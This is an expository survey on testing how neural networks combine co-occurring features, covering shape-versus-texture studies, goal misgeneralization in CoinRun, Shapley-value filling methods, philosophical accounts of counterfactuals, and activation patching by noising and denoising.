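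Their scores identify a network that follows one property, but are less useful for identifying one that combines properties. In the example with red and square, an AND network agrees with colour in three of the four cases and with shape in three, so it scores 75% for both, as does an OR network. This may matter for another of their experiments, on photographs of faces. The networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but no single property accounted for their perfect accuracy on the combinations used in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a further, unlabelled cue. However, a network that took a majority vote of the three properties would also get every training combination right, and would score 75% for each property. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking at the outputs for individual combinations, but not from the averages alone.

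### Networks can prefer the less reliable feature

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used 100,000 drawings that covered every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They selected training sets in which two properties always matched, trained networks on them, and used linear probes to see what the upper layers represented. When colour and shape matched, the probes read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture matched, they read shape better than texture. The order was the same in networks with random parameters, so the preference seems to be present before training.

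A feature that a probe can read may not affect the network's output, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested reliance directly in a simpler setting, using strings of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can detect, and the second half contained a hard one, which requires an XOR. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples, while the researchers varied how reliably the easy one did. They measured how much the network used each feature by testing it on strings in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

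Once the easy feature was right in 80% of examples, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, which was right in 90%. If the two features erred independently, they disagreed in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the training examples, and the hard feature matched the label in most of these mixed cases. The network was small and had only 256 training examples, and a larger training set might have changed the result. Still, a network can train on mixed cases without learning the rule they support.

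### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found the same ambiguity in a video game. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The agent in this study played CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

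Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

The raw success rate alone would not have shown this. An agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often it would have hit an invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, shows why such a baseline matters. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

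Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the end has several features, including its wall and its position at the far right. To separate these two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so it was heading right rather than towards the wall. Each set of mixed cases separates only the features that the researcher has thought of, and any others still occur together.

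In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. This shows that the agent usually chooses by colour when colour and shape favour different objects, but not that it ignores shape, because it might have gone to the red line if there had been no gem.

### Do image classifiers rely on shape or on texture?

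The difference between setting features in conflict and removing one of them is central to a long-running dispute about how networks recognise objects in photographs. A cat's outline and fur nearly always appear together, so a network could recognise cats by either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set the two in conflict using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image model, already trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the texture.

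In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by suppressing one feature at a time. They suppressed texture by smoothing the image with a filter that preserves edges, and shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline (global shape), and a finer one also breaks up the object's parts (local shape). A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without global shape, and only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods reduce this dependence.

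Both findings could be true of the same network. For example, a network could give a category 2 points if the shape fits and 3 if the texture fits, then choose the category with the most points.

| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape, cat's texture | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's shape, texture smoothed away | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Shape scrambled, cat's texture | 3 | 0 | Cat |
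| Cat's shape, elephant's texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

In the conflict picture, this network follows texture every time. Removing the texture doesn't change the answer, because 2 points are still enough to win. "Without a cat's texture" can mean that the texture is missing or that another animal's texture has replaced it, and the verdict depends on which the researcher chooses.

Burgert and colleagues came close to having the four cases, although neither study set out to measure interaction. In supplementary tests on several collections of photographs, they suppressed two features at once and found that accuracy fell nearly to zero when only colour remained. If that also held for the ResNet-50 above, its contrast for texture and local shape would be roughly 1 - 0.80 - 0.28 + 0 = -0.08, so the effects of the two features would be close to additive. But this is an average over images, and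 the network may need both features to classify some photographs and only one to classify others.

An accuracy drop also depends on how much damage the suppression does. By Burgert and colleagues' image measures, shuffling the finer grid left 18% of the original shape score, whereas the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture score. The shape test may simply have been harsher, but it is hard to be sure because the two scores measure different things, and equal percentage losses may not do equal damage.

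Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure the suppression of shape and of texture on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated the ratio of the distance between categories to the spread within them. They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at strengths that reduced this ratio by about the same proportion. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which again suggested that the networks rely more on texture.

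The reversal could come from the choice of operations as well as from the common scale, because Jiang and colleagues warped the image instead of shuffling its pieces and blurred it instead of applying the edge-preserving filter. In a pilot test at fixed settings, before they had matched anything, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Burgert and colleagues had found that a blur of this kind leaves 66% of the shape score, while their filter leaves 80%, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models and images they used, which seems right. The evidence that CNNs tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape is stronger than the evidence about which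 of the two they need more.

### Did the network learn its response to mixed cases?

One objection to all these tests is that training never shaped the response they measure. Nothing in training encouraged or discouraged calling a red circle a target, so the shape classifier's answer to a red circle would reveal a bias of the learning procedure rather than anything it learned from the data.

Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for colour across different types of network and different random starting points. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar order of features when they probed untrained networks. The training data favoured neither colour nor shape, so the trained networks did not learn from it that colour matters and shape doesn't.

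But the claim that a network follows colour is about what it does now. Its parameters determine an answer to red circles however they came to have their values. If a hospital begins to stamp every X-ray, the doctor will get whatever answer the classifier gives to a stamp without a shadow, and she will have little interest in whether to call it learned. (Whether a case that never occurs should count is a different matter.)

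The objection does give a reason to test more thoroughly, because no training example constrains the mixed cases and the network's answers to them may not follow one simple rule. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions and the critic, which estimated future reward, trained together on the same levels but came to depend on different features. The agent went through the permeable wall, while the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The presence of a coin did not noticeably change those estimates.

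It therefore makes sense to test many different mixed cases and to repeat the training several times. If ten networks give the same result, it probably reflects how the learning procedure handles such data. If their results differ, each result describes only the network it came from.

### Artificial mixed cases can be odd in other ways

Unlike a red circle, a cat with an elephant's skin is a strange picture, and a network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues knew of this problem. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which CNNs did badly, then turned to style transfer because it keeps the image statistics more natural. They also noted that many of the resulting pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

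Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how hard it is to recognise the shape and the texture in pictures of one category's object repainted with another category's texture. When CNNs could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape's category in 4% of the pictures and the texture's in 21%. When they could choose only from a restricted set, as in earlier tests, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The share of shape answers among the correct ones is thus about 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set. People agreed well about the shapes but poorly about the textures, for which the agreement score was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Burgert and colleagues add that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage, and that the borrowed textures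 still contain colours and pieces of outline.

Such oddities can even make an additive network look like a detector of combinations. Suppose that an artificial picture lowers the network's score by d, whatever the picture shows. If only the mixed cases are artificial, the researcher measures

f11 - (f10 - d) - (f01 - d) + f00,

which is the true contrast plus 2d, so an adder appears to have a positive interaction. If the researcher makes all four cases by the same process, each of them loses d and the losses cancel. For the animal pictures, this would mean also repainting a cat with the fur of another cat. The cancellation is exact only if the process costs the same in every case, but even a rough control would show whether repainting alone confuses the network.

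This objection is therefore much stronger against altered photographs than against the drawings of Scimeca and colleagues or the levels of CoinRun, where one program produces both familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Shuffling and blurring have the same weakness as style transfer. Burgert and colleagues warn that shuffling leaves block-like patterns that could themselves affect a network.

Kim and colleagues propose a cleaner set of 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape and half by texture. With all labels available, CNNs recognise 46% of its shapes and 63% of its textures. They also report sensitivity to shape and texture separately, because the ratio between the two is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

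### What retraining can show

An engineer can also put the mixed cases into the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. On the conflict pictures, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

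Retraining produces a network with different parameters, so the retrained ResNet-50's bias toward shape is no evidence that the original network used shape. Finding out which rule an existing network follows requires testing that network.

Retraining can still help interpret the test. The rise to 81% shows that this type of network can classify by shape, so the original's preference for texture can't be a limitation of the design. It also shows that the conflict pictures contain enough shape information for a network to use, despite the problems Kim and colleagues describe. However, the retrained network had been trained on repainted images, so the original may have done worse partly because the style was unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues reduced this difference in familiarity by using different repainting methods for training and testing, but could not remove it.

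The number of mixed cases needed to change the rule varies. Two per cent made a large difference in CoinRun, but Hermann and Lampinen's small network preferred the less reliable feature even though the two features disagreed in about a quarter of its examples. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the goal always lay near one corner, then gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. An engineer who retrains a network on decorrelated data therefore also has to test the new network on mixed cases that were not in its training set.

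## Should inputs that never occur naturally count?

We can test the shape classifier on a red circle, but it is less clear that the result counts as evidence about a network that will never receive one in use. Statisticians have long had a similar argument about feature importance, a score for how much a model relies on each of its inputs. To score a feature, they have to replace it with something else, which often produces an input that never occurs naturally. Some statisticians accept only natural inputs, some accept all inputs, and some choose based on the purpose of the score.

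### Shuffled features and extrapolation

A popular way to score a feature is to shuffle its values among the examples and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that this creates impossible cases when features are related. If a medical model takes sex and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. The model was never trained on such cases, so the score depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

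Hooker and Mentch measured the problem in a simulation where they knew the right answer. The output was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and five of the features had a weight of 1. When all ten varied independently, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. They then gave two of the five a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

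In a smaller experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data in which only one of two correlated features affected the target. The networks' outputs differed much more away from the data than near it. This is the best argument for counting only natural inputs. If networks that fit the data about equally well give different outputs for pregnant men, any one network's output is largely due to chance.

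But the accident is still a fact about that network. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by how well they match the process that generated the data. In the smaller experiment, the random forests did respond to the irrelevant feature in regions without data. A score that includes this response misleads someone who wants to learn about the process, but it describes the forest correctly.

Their alternatives stay within the natural data. One is to shuffle a feature only among examples that are alike in other respects, and another is to train a new model without it. Consider a classifier trained on blue circles and red squares. Pictures of the same shape all have the same colour, so shuffling colour among them changes nothing. A new network trained without colour can use shape instead and loses no accuracy. Both methods therefore give colour zero importance, and they do the same for shape, whichever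 feature the original network uses. For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the pair together and retraining. Here the new network would have to guess, which shows that the task requires at least one of the two features but not which one the original network uses.

Criticism of shuffling has continued. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that extrapolation errors appear in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance, and proposes restricted versions that reduce or eliminate them. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that shuffling assumes the data cover the combinations it creates. If they don't, a model that predicts well on the data may predict poorly on shuffled inputs. The assumption is false when two features always occur together.

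### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The sharpest form of the dispute concerns Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a network, the features are the members, and v(S) is the network's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of a feature is the average increase in v when it is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. For two features A and B, the value of A is

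½ [v(A) - v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) - v(B)].

A network can't run on half an input, so something has to stand in for the features that are not in S. Matched filling takes them from natural inputs that share the listed features. Independent filling takes them from natural inputs chosen at random, whatever the listed features are. (The literature calls the matched version "conditional", "observational" or "on-manifold", and the independent version "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold".)

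Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend matched filling. Independent filling splices together pieces of different inputs, and a network trained on real inputs may respond unpredictably to the result. They illustrate this with an outlier detector. In 99% of their artificial data, 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1%, five features followed the opposite value, and a correct explanation should rank these five highest. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Matched filling failed far less often. Splicing makes features disagree with one another, so independent filling creates the kind of input the detector flags as an outlier.

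Frye and colleagues also argue that independent filling can hide discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex was switched. The retrained network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its Shapley value for sex was zero under independent filling. Presumably it had come to rely on other features correlated with sex. Matched filling gave sex a similar importance in both networks.

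Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite side. They distinguish a real property, such as a person's sex, from the value someone enters into the program. Changing that value doesn't change the other inputs, so a researcher measuring its effect should not adjust them to match. In one of their examples, two features are always equal, and a function returns the first and ignores the second. Matched filling gives the ignored feature a nonzero Shapley value, whereas independent filling gives it zero.

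*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) raises the same objection to a related score that divides the variance of the output among the features. If a function uses only one of two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the unused feature is still assigned ρ²/2 of the variance, or about 40% when ρ is 0.9.

Janzing and colleagues also report experiments with linear functions, in which independent filling comes closer to the correct attribution. These experiments add little to the argument, because the attribution they treat as correct is a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent filling computes for a linear function. Their position has nevertheless become common in practice, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely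 used software fill in features independently by default.

### The same four rules under each method

Suppose red (A) and square (B) always occur together, each in half of the pictures, and a researcher wants to explain why the classifier gives a red square a score of 1. She measures interaction with

v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(none),

which is the interaction contrast with expected outputs in place of actual ones. The training data allow the classifier to follow any of the four rules from the table of co-occurring features: AND, OR, red alone or square alone.

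With matched filling, a picture known to be red is always a red square, so v(A) is f11. For the same reason, v(B) is also f11. If nothing is known, the picture is equally likely to be a red square or a blue circle, so v(none) is (f11 + f00)/2. The total is

f11 - f11 - f11 + (f11 + f00)/2 = -(f11 - f00)/2,

which is -0.5 for every rule. The mixed cases f10 and f01 don't appear in the formula at all.

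With independent filling, a picture known to be red is equally likely to be a square or a circle. So v(A) is (f11 + f10)/2 and v(B) is (f11 + f01)/2, while v(none) stays the same because no feature is listed. The total is now

(f11 - f10 - f01 + f00)/2,

or half the interaction contrast.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that fills in the unlisted features by drawing each one separately, which also breaks the links among them. The analysts in its study rated this version the clearest, although its inputs are the furthest from natural ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists a simpler option, replacing features with the values of a fixed reference input. If the reference is a blue circle, the result is the contrast itself.

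| Rule | Matched filling | Independent filling | Each feature drawn separately | Blue circle as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | -0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +1 |
| OR | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 | -1 |
| Red alone | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square alone | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods that use mixed cases give the same sign for each interaction and find no interaction in the same rules. Their scores differ only by a constant factor.

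The -0.5 from matched filling correctly measures how the information from the two features overlaps. Learning that a picture is red raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and so does learning that it is a square. Learning both also raises it only to 1, a gain 0.5 smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. This is true of all four networks, and it would help someone predict the classifier's output on natural pictures from incomplete information. But it doesn't show how the classifier combines the two features. Someone who expected independent filling would mistake the -0.5 of an AND network for evidence of OR.

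Independent filling correctly describes the function the network computes. It distinguishes AND from OR, and both from a network that uses only one feature, because it includes the network's outputs for red circles and blue squares. The score will also be erratic if those outputs are erratic.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction score does not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. Suppose a network outputs 2 for a red circle, 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. Its contrast is 1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -1, the same as for OR, although here square weakens the effect of red instead of substituting for it.

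Ordinary Shapley values are even less informative. With independent filling, red and square each get 0.25 in both an AND network and an OR network. A network that responds only to red is distinguishable, because red gets 0.5 and square gets 0. With matched filling, both features get 0.25 under all four rules. A researcher studying combinations therefore needs both the interaction score and a suitable way to fill in features.

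The two methods can disagree even when the features don't always occur together. If half the pictures are red, half are squares, and a fraction q of the red pictures are squares, then for an AND network, matched filling gives 1 - 1.5q and independent filling gives q/2.

| Red pictures that are squares | Matched filling, AND network | Independent filling, AND network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
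| 67% | 0 | +0.33 |
| 98% | -0.47 | +0.49 |
| 100% | -0.5 | +0.5 |

When the features are unrelated, the two methods give the same answer. When more than two-thirds of red pictures are squares (a correlation of only 1/3), matched filling gives an AND network a negative score. The independent score also changes with q, but for any network it equals q/2 times the interaction contrast, so it always has the same sign as the contrast.

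### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is right in general, and give an example in favour of each. In the example favouring independent filling, a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from independent filling than with the one from matched filling. Matched filling spreads credit to correlated features that may have no effect on the model's output.

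The other example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Matched filling found more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes the model ignored. A biologist would want this, since she is interested in the genes rather than the model.

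The loan example favors independent filling because it sets one input to its average and leaves the others alone, which is the change that independent filling measures. A real applicant who raises her income may also reduce her debts. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the right method for real changes depends on why the features vary together. In its analysis of linear models with two features, the values are the same as those from independent filling if the features share a common cause, and the same as those from matched filling if the features influence each other. Advising applicants therefore requires knowing what causes their features to vary together, as well as how the model works.

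In the gene example, Chen and colleagues did about as well without matched filling. They trained a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and explained it with independent filling. That took seconds, whereas matched filling took six hours. They conclude that most explanations should be true to the model.

Later work often treats the two methods as answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends independent filling for debugging and finding mechanisms, and matched filling for measuring how well a feature predicts the output on the observed data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the distinction to fairness audits and compares both methods on US census data. But disagreement remains. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for matched filling, says that independent filling is known to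 give misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also mainly uses matched filling, but grants that this method can credit a feature the model never uses.

Under this division, the right method for the census networks depends on the auditor's question. If she asks whether switching the entry for sex would change a prediction, independent filling is correct to give the second network a zero, because the switch almost never would. Matched filling suits the question of whether a network's predictions differ between men and women, and it correctly treats the two networks alike because they are nearly alike in that respect.

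Stating a claim limits researchers' freedom to choose whichever inputs produce the result they want. The claim that a network responds to red and square together, but to neither alone, is about red circles and blue squares, even if no one ever encounters them. Natural inputs can't support or refute it. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart, and for natural inputs the four rules form such a class. A researcher who accepts only natural inputs should therefore describe the class and make no claim about the combination.

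The claim doesn't require every possible input either. A red circle is an ordinary picture with an unfamiliar combination of features. Independent filling produces pictures like this if the features are colour and shape, but something close to noise if they are single pixels. Frye and colleagues show pixel-level splices of handwritten digits, and they are right that the outputs for them tell us little. Their objection is much weaker against a red circle, so how far it applies depends on the size of the pieces that the researcher recombines.

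Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by describing inputs in terms of independent factors, since the two methods then agree. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) develops this idea by transforming the features into independent ones before scoring them. This can help with partly correlated features. But if red and square always occur together, the natural data contain only one factor, which distinguishes red squares from blue circles. The transformed features no longer separate colour from shape, so they can't be used to test whether the network needs both.

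### Nearest possible worlds

Philosophers need a rule for choosing counterfactuals when they analyse sentences of the form "if this had not happened, that would not have happened". David Lewis's rule is to consider the nearest possible worlds where the supposition is true, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. Robert Nozick used this rule in his theory of knowledge. According to *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (Melchior, 2021), Nozick counts a belief as sensitive if the person does not hold it in the nearest worlds where it is false and she uses the same method to form a belief. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* traces conditions of this type to work by Fred Dretske and others in the early 1970s.

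Under this rule, the shape classifier's "yes" to a red square would be sensitive to red-and-square if the classifier outputs "no" for the nearest pictures that are not red squares. The rule covers only the nearest such pictures, although a picture can differ from a red square in several ways.

| Nearest picture that is not a red square | Rules that pass the test |
|---|---|
| Blue square | AND, red alone |
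| Red circle | AND, square alone |
| Blue square and red circle, equally near | AND |
| Blue circle | AND, OR, red alone, square alone |

If a red square always loses its color more easily than its shape, the test uses only blue squares. A network that tracks red and ignores shape then counts as sensitive to the combination, even though it would also output "yes" for a red circle.

The same problem arises for beliefs. *Sensitivity*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, describes someone who believes "I have a headache and I have all my limbs" solely because she has a headache. This would most easily be false if her headache went away, and then she would no longer believe it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, even though a headache is no evidence about limbs. Wolff, in *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia article on Nozick, notes the related consequence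 that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. Nozick pointed this out himself, but many philosophers regard it as a refutation of the account.

*Sensitivity* proposes that knowing a conjunction requires a sensitive belief in each of its parts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, Becker tentatively proposes the same thing in response to a puzzle. Henry drives through an area full of fake barns, none of which is red, and sees a real red barn. His belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because without the red barn he would have seen something that wasn't red. His belief that it is a barn isn't sensitive, because he might have been looking at a fake. Under the proposal, he therefore doesn't know that it is a red barn.

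For the classifier, this means checking the nearest pictures that aren't red and, separately, the nearest pictures that aren't square. If these are a blue square and a red circle, only AND passes. The repair therefore returns to removing one feature at a time, which leaves the blue circle untested.

The repair also depends on a measure of distance, and the obvious measures rank pictures differently. Suppose the red square is on a white background and distance is the number of pixels that change. Turning the square blue changes all of its pixels, while trimming it to the largest circle that fits inside changes only 21% of them. The red circle is therefore nearer, and a network that tracks only squareness passes the unrepaired test. If distance instead depends on how often a picture occurs, the more common picture is nearer, and if neither the blue square nor the red circle ever occurs, the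 measure can't rank them. Philosophers usually appeal to an intuitive sense of similarity between worlds, which gives little guidance about pictures.

One part of Lewis's account does bear on the Shapley dispute. As Melchior explains, Lewis distinguishes counterfactuals that hold the past fixed until the supposed change from "backtracking" ones, which allow the past to differ. Suppose a drawing program flips a coin to choose between a red square and a blue circle, and draws the red square. On a backtracking reading, if the picture had not been red, the coin would have landed the other way and the picture would have been a blue circle. If the past is held fixed, the coin flip and the shape stay the same and only the colour changes, giving a blue square. Backtracking thus resembles matched filling, and holding the past fixed resembles independent filling. Lewis argued that only non-backtracking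 counterfactuals can be used to analyse causal dependence. If he was right, testing the claim that red causes the network's output requires the blue square, even though the program never draws one.

### Relevant alternatives

Another approach, which goes back to Dretske and Alvin Goldman, replaces distance with relevance. To know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, but not every alternative. In Dretske's example, a visitor at a zoo sees a zebra. She can tell it from other animals the zoo might keep there, but not from a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. The painted mule is not ordinarily a relevant alternative, so she still knows that she is looking at a zebra. In Goldman's example, a driver who recognises an ordinary barn from the road normally knows that it is a barn, but not if the area is full of convincing fakes, because their presence makes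 them relevant alternatives.

This handles combinations better than the nearest-worlds rule does. A blue square and a red circle can both be relevant even if one is much further from the original picture, so a network that tracks only red can't pass just because the colour is easier to change than the shape. It also fits the fact that circumstances affect which tests matter. When the hospital begins to stamp every X-ray, a stamp without a lung shadow becomes a relevant alternative, just as the fakes become relevant when someone builds them.

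The theory's weakness is that it doesn't say what makes an alternative relevant. If relevance depends only on the surroundings, a combination that never occurs is never relevant, and the theory becomes the view that only natural inputs count. If relevance depends on the researcher's interests, the theory becomes a version of the view that purpose decides. For combinations, the claim being tested helps to determine which alternatives are relevant. A researcher who says that a network responds to red and square together is denying that it responds to red alone or to square alone. Red shapes that aren't square and squares that aren't red test those alternatives, so they are relevant whether or not they occur naturally. By contrast, an image of random static is relevant only if the researcher claims that the network ignores static or expects to use the network where static might appear.

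### Woodward's range of stability

James Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, asks how far circumstances can change before a dependence breaks down. He calls a causal claim "sensitive" if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail under various changes to them. Interpretability researchers use the word differently. When they call a network sensitive to red, they mean that red affects the output. Woodward would call this effect sensitive if it disappears when, say, the background changes, and insensitive if it persists.

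Woodward illustrates the difference with Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. The rock would also have broken the bottle a little earlier, ten feet to the right or in slightly warmer weather. Now suppose that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but it would not if Billy left or had never made the promise. Woodward observes that people hesitate over such cases. Some deny that the scratch caused the breaking, while others accept that it did but find the statement misleading.

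On his account, a nonzero interaction contrast also means that the effect of red is not stable when the shape changes. In an AND network, the effect of red disappears if square is removed, much as the effect of Suzy's scratch disappears if Billy leaves, while in a network that follows red alone, the effect of red stays the same. The four rules differ in how stable each feature's effect is, and natural inputs can't reveal the difference if the shape never changes while the colour stays fixed.

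Woodward measures stability over "neighbourhoods" of changes around the actual circumstances, and gives most weight to changes that are small, relevant or important. Like the other rules, this leaves the choice of range to judgement. But stability comes in degrees, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance whether an unnatural input counts. She can report that red raises the score on squares of every size and against every background she tried, but not on circles. A reader who cares only about natural pictures can ignore the result for circles.

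Woodward's account does not suit claims about combinations in one respect. He thinks that people care mainly about whether the effect would still follow the cause in other circumstances, and less about whether it would still be absent without the cause. A network that responds to red alone does well by this standard, since it outputs "yes" for red squares of every size and on every background. But it is a poor detector of red squares because it also outputs "yes" for red circles. Testing red squares in more settings would never reveal this, so the researcher also has to test inputs that lack one of the features, across a range of settings.

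## What does changing internal features separately and together measure?

When no natural input is red without being square, a researcher can still try to create that case inside the network by patching the activations that carry one feature and leaving those that carry the other unchanged. The network might never reach such a state by itself. What she measures depends on which run she starts from and whether she patches components one at a time or together.

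### Noising and denoising start from different cases

Suppose component A of the shape classifier carries "red" and component B carries "square". The researcher runs the network on a normal input, a red square, and on an altered one, a blue circle. Noising means patching activity from the altered run into the normal run, and denoising means the reverse.

Noising A takes the network from "both" to "square only", so its effect is f11 - f01. Denoising A takes it from "neither" to "red only", so its effect is f10 - f00. Both experiments change the same component, but noising measures the effect of red among squares and denoising measures it among circles. The difference between the two results is the interaction contrast.

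Heimersheim and Nanda use simple gates to show that a researcher can find different inputs by noising than by denoising. In an AND gate, noising either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so she finds both inputs. Denoising either one leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still altered, so she finds neither. In an OR gate, noising either input changes nothing, because the other one is enough, but denoising either restores the output, so she finds both inputs only by denoising. If the gate adds its inputs, she finds both with either method.

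| Gate | Effect of noising A or B alone | Effect of denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Adding | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, which moves information between word positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". The altered prompt consists of random words.

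Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words all matter. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head or either word does not. The neuron's saved activity already contains the result of combining the two words, so restoring it doesn't show how the network combined them. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more altered prompts, one replacing only "Nobel" and the other only "Peace". These mixed cases show which component depends on which word.

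### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply this reasoning to whole circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, and its edges are the connections between its components. Chen and colleagues search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

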